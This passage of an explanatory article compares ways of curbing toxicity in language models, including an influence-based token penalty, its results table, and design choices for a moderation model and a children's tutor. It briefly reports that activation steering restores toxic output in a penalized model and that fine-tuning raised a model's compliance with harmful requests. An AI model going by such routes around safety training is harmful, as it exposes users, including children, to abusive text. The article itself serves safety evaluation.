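*g*ₜₒₓ is the average direction in which the model's parameters must move to make the toxic examples more likely, and *g*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ is the same for the harmless examples. ∇*L* is the gradient of the training loss on the token, so −∇*L* is roughly the direction in which learning that token moves the parameters. *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to each parameter. A high score means that learning the token pushes the model toward toxic text more than toward harmless text. Subtracting the harmless direction stops common words such as "the" from scoring highly.

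The method selects the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors, starting with documents that contain many of them, up to 2% of the corpus. The model then trains to reduce this loss:

**loss = −Σ log *p*(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log *p*(selected tokens)**

The loss falls when the model gives ordinary tokens a higher probability and selected tokens a lower one. The researchers set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 1. If λ were 0, the model would read the selected tokens without learning to predict them, like one of the medical models in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

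The penalty seems to matter. When the researchers used a simpler influence score only to remove documents, removing the most influential 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The table shows their results for a model with a billion parameters. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, according to Detoxify and a classifier trained to catch subtle toxicity.

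| | Toxic generation | Subtle toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 59.1 | 56.3 | 50.9 |
| Word list | 44.8 | 45.5 | 49.8 |
| Toxicity classifier | 35.7 | 41.0 | 49.1 |
| DPO | 43.3 | 40.6 | 54.4 |
| RAD | 13.8 | 27.8 | 52.2 |
| *IF-GUIDE* | 6.5 | 23.0 | 46.4 |

*IF-GUIDE* beats the classifier filter by a factor of more than five on the first measure but less than two on the second. The second measure is probably more reliable, because Detoxify helped choose the toxic examples and also produced the scores for the first. The penalized model was the worst of the group on LAMBADA, and its perplexity on non-toxic web text was 19% higher than the untreated model's. The paper predicts a smaller drop in performance with more training data, but its largest pretraining experiments used only a billion distinct tokens.

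The method does not seem to erase what a model knows about toxicity. The researchers found a direction in the penalized model's activations that separated toxic prompts from harmless ones. When they steered the model the opposite way along that direction, it continued every test prompt with toxic text. Anyone with the weights could presumably do the same. The main experiments measured generation, fluency and resistance to attack, not whether the model could still recognize toxic text, but the direction suggests that it keeps some of that ability.

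Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Using a 160-million-parameter model and other speed-ups cut this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens chosen worked nearly as well. At that rate, scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take about 112,500 processor-hours, assuming that such a small model could choose tokens for a very large one. The paper describes the method as impractical for the largest commercial models.

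Developers can also apply the penalty to an existing model. In tests, about 400 million tokens of further training substantially reduced toxicity in models with up to 12 billion parameters and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%. This approach is therefore realistic for a company that can't afford to pretrain a model.

### Choosing for a content-moderation model

Suppose a company is building a model to screen a million posts a day, of which 1% are abusive. Each percentage point of abuse the model misses lets through 100 abusive posts a day, while flagging one percent of the harmless posts by mistake affects 9,900. The company should therefore set an acceptable rate of false alarms and compare how much abuse each model catches at that rate.

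The company should also measure false alarms separately for harmless posts that mention minority groups, quote abuse to rebut it, or use a minority dialect. How often the model generates toxic text matters little if it only outputs a decision. The company should make all these measurements after it has fine-tuned the models on its own labelled posts, because fine-tuning might remove differences between the base models.

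A reasonable first attempt would apply a quality filter but no toxicity filter, keep whatever share of toxic text the audit finds, perhaps 4%, and label the toxic passages. The 2023 ablations support keeping the text, since stricter toxicity filters made models worse at recognising toxic text. The 4% share is a judgement. Labelling is also a judgement, because INST and filtering had almost the same effect on recognition in the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

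The company could then train a second model with a toxic share of 10%. In the 4chan experiment, recognition kept improving well above that share, but a single forum is a poor sample of the abuse on most platforms, so the extra text should come from many sources. It should also include harmless posts about the groups that the abuse targets. No experiment has tested this mixture.

If the second model catches at least one percentage point more abuse at the same rate of false alarms, and does so in repeated training runs, the company should use the higher share. It should go back to 4% if false alarms rise for any of the groups it checks. The company could also try a third model, trained on filtered text with a toxic share below 1%. If that model does as well as the others, the company should choose it, because it could also write replies to users with less risk. The one-point threshold is also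 a judgement, and a platform with more abuse might accept a smaller gain.

### Choosing for a children's tutor

For a tutor, toxic generation matters most. If 100,000 children each receive 20 replies a day and one reply in 10,000 is toxic, up to 200 children a day could see a toxic reply. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 test replies with no toxic ones among them. The company can use RealToxicityPrompts to compare base models, but the final test needs realistic questions from children, including rude ones, and people should read the replies that a classifier flags.

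The company should repeat the test after fine-tuning the model on its own lessons, because fine-tuning on school mathematics made Maini and colleagues' ordinary model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The third measurement is how often the tutor refuses or avoids legitimate questions, for example about slavery, the Holocaust or puberty. The tutor's own ability to recognize bullying or abuse in what a child writes matters less, because the company can use a separate classifier to detect it.

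A sensible starting point is to combine the quality filter with a toxicity filter strict enough to leave a toxic share below 0.5%. From the start of pretraining, the company should also include carefully checked rewrites of pages on difficult subjects and examples of refusals. The results for filtering followed by DPO support starting with cleaner text, and the safety pretraining results support adding rewrites and refusals. The 0.5% figure is a judgement, since no study has compared such low shares in a tutor or anything similar.

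The company should compare several runs of this model with several runs of one trained on the same corpus without the toxicity filter. If the filtered model complies with more harmful requests after the lessons, and the gap is larger than the usual difference between runs, the company should put some of the original pages back with warning markers. If the filtered model avoids too many history or health questions, the filter is probably removing pages that discuss harm without promoting it, and the company should raise the threshold or rewrite more of those pages.

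It should also check that the tutor can still teach. In the safety pretraining experiments, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 7.0% with ordinary data to 4.7% with rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Both models were far too weak to teach mathematics, so a larger model may not show the same drop. A similar loss in a working tutor would be a good reason to use less of the added text.

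Most companies that build tutors will start from someone else's base model, so they can run the same tests on several models and choose the best. If none is clean enough, further training with a penalty on toxic tokens is worth trying before DPO or other safety training. In *IF-GUIDE*'s experiments, DPO further reduced toxic generation in three of the four penalized models but slightly increased it in the fourth, so companies should retest the model after each step.
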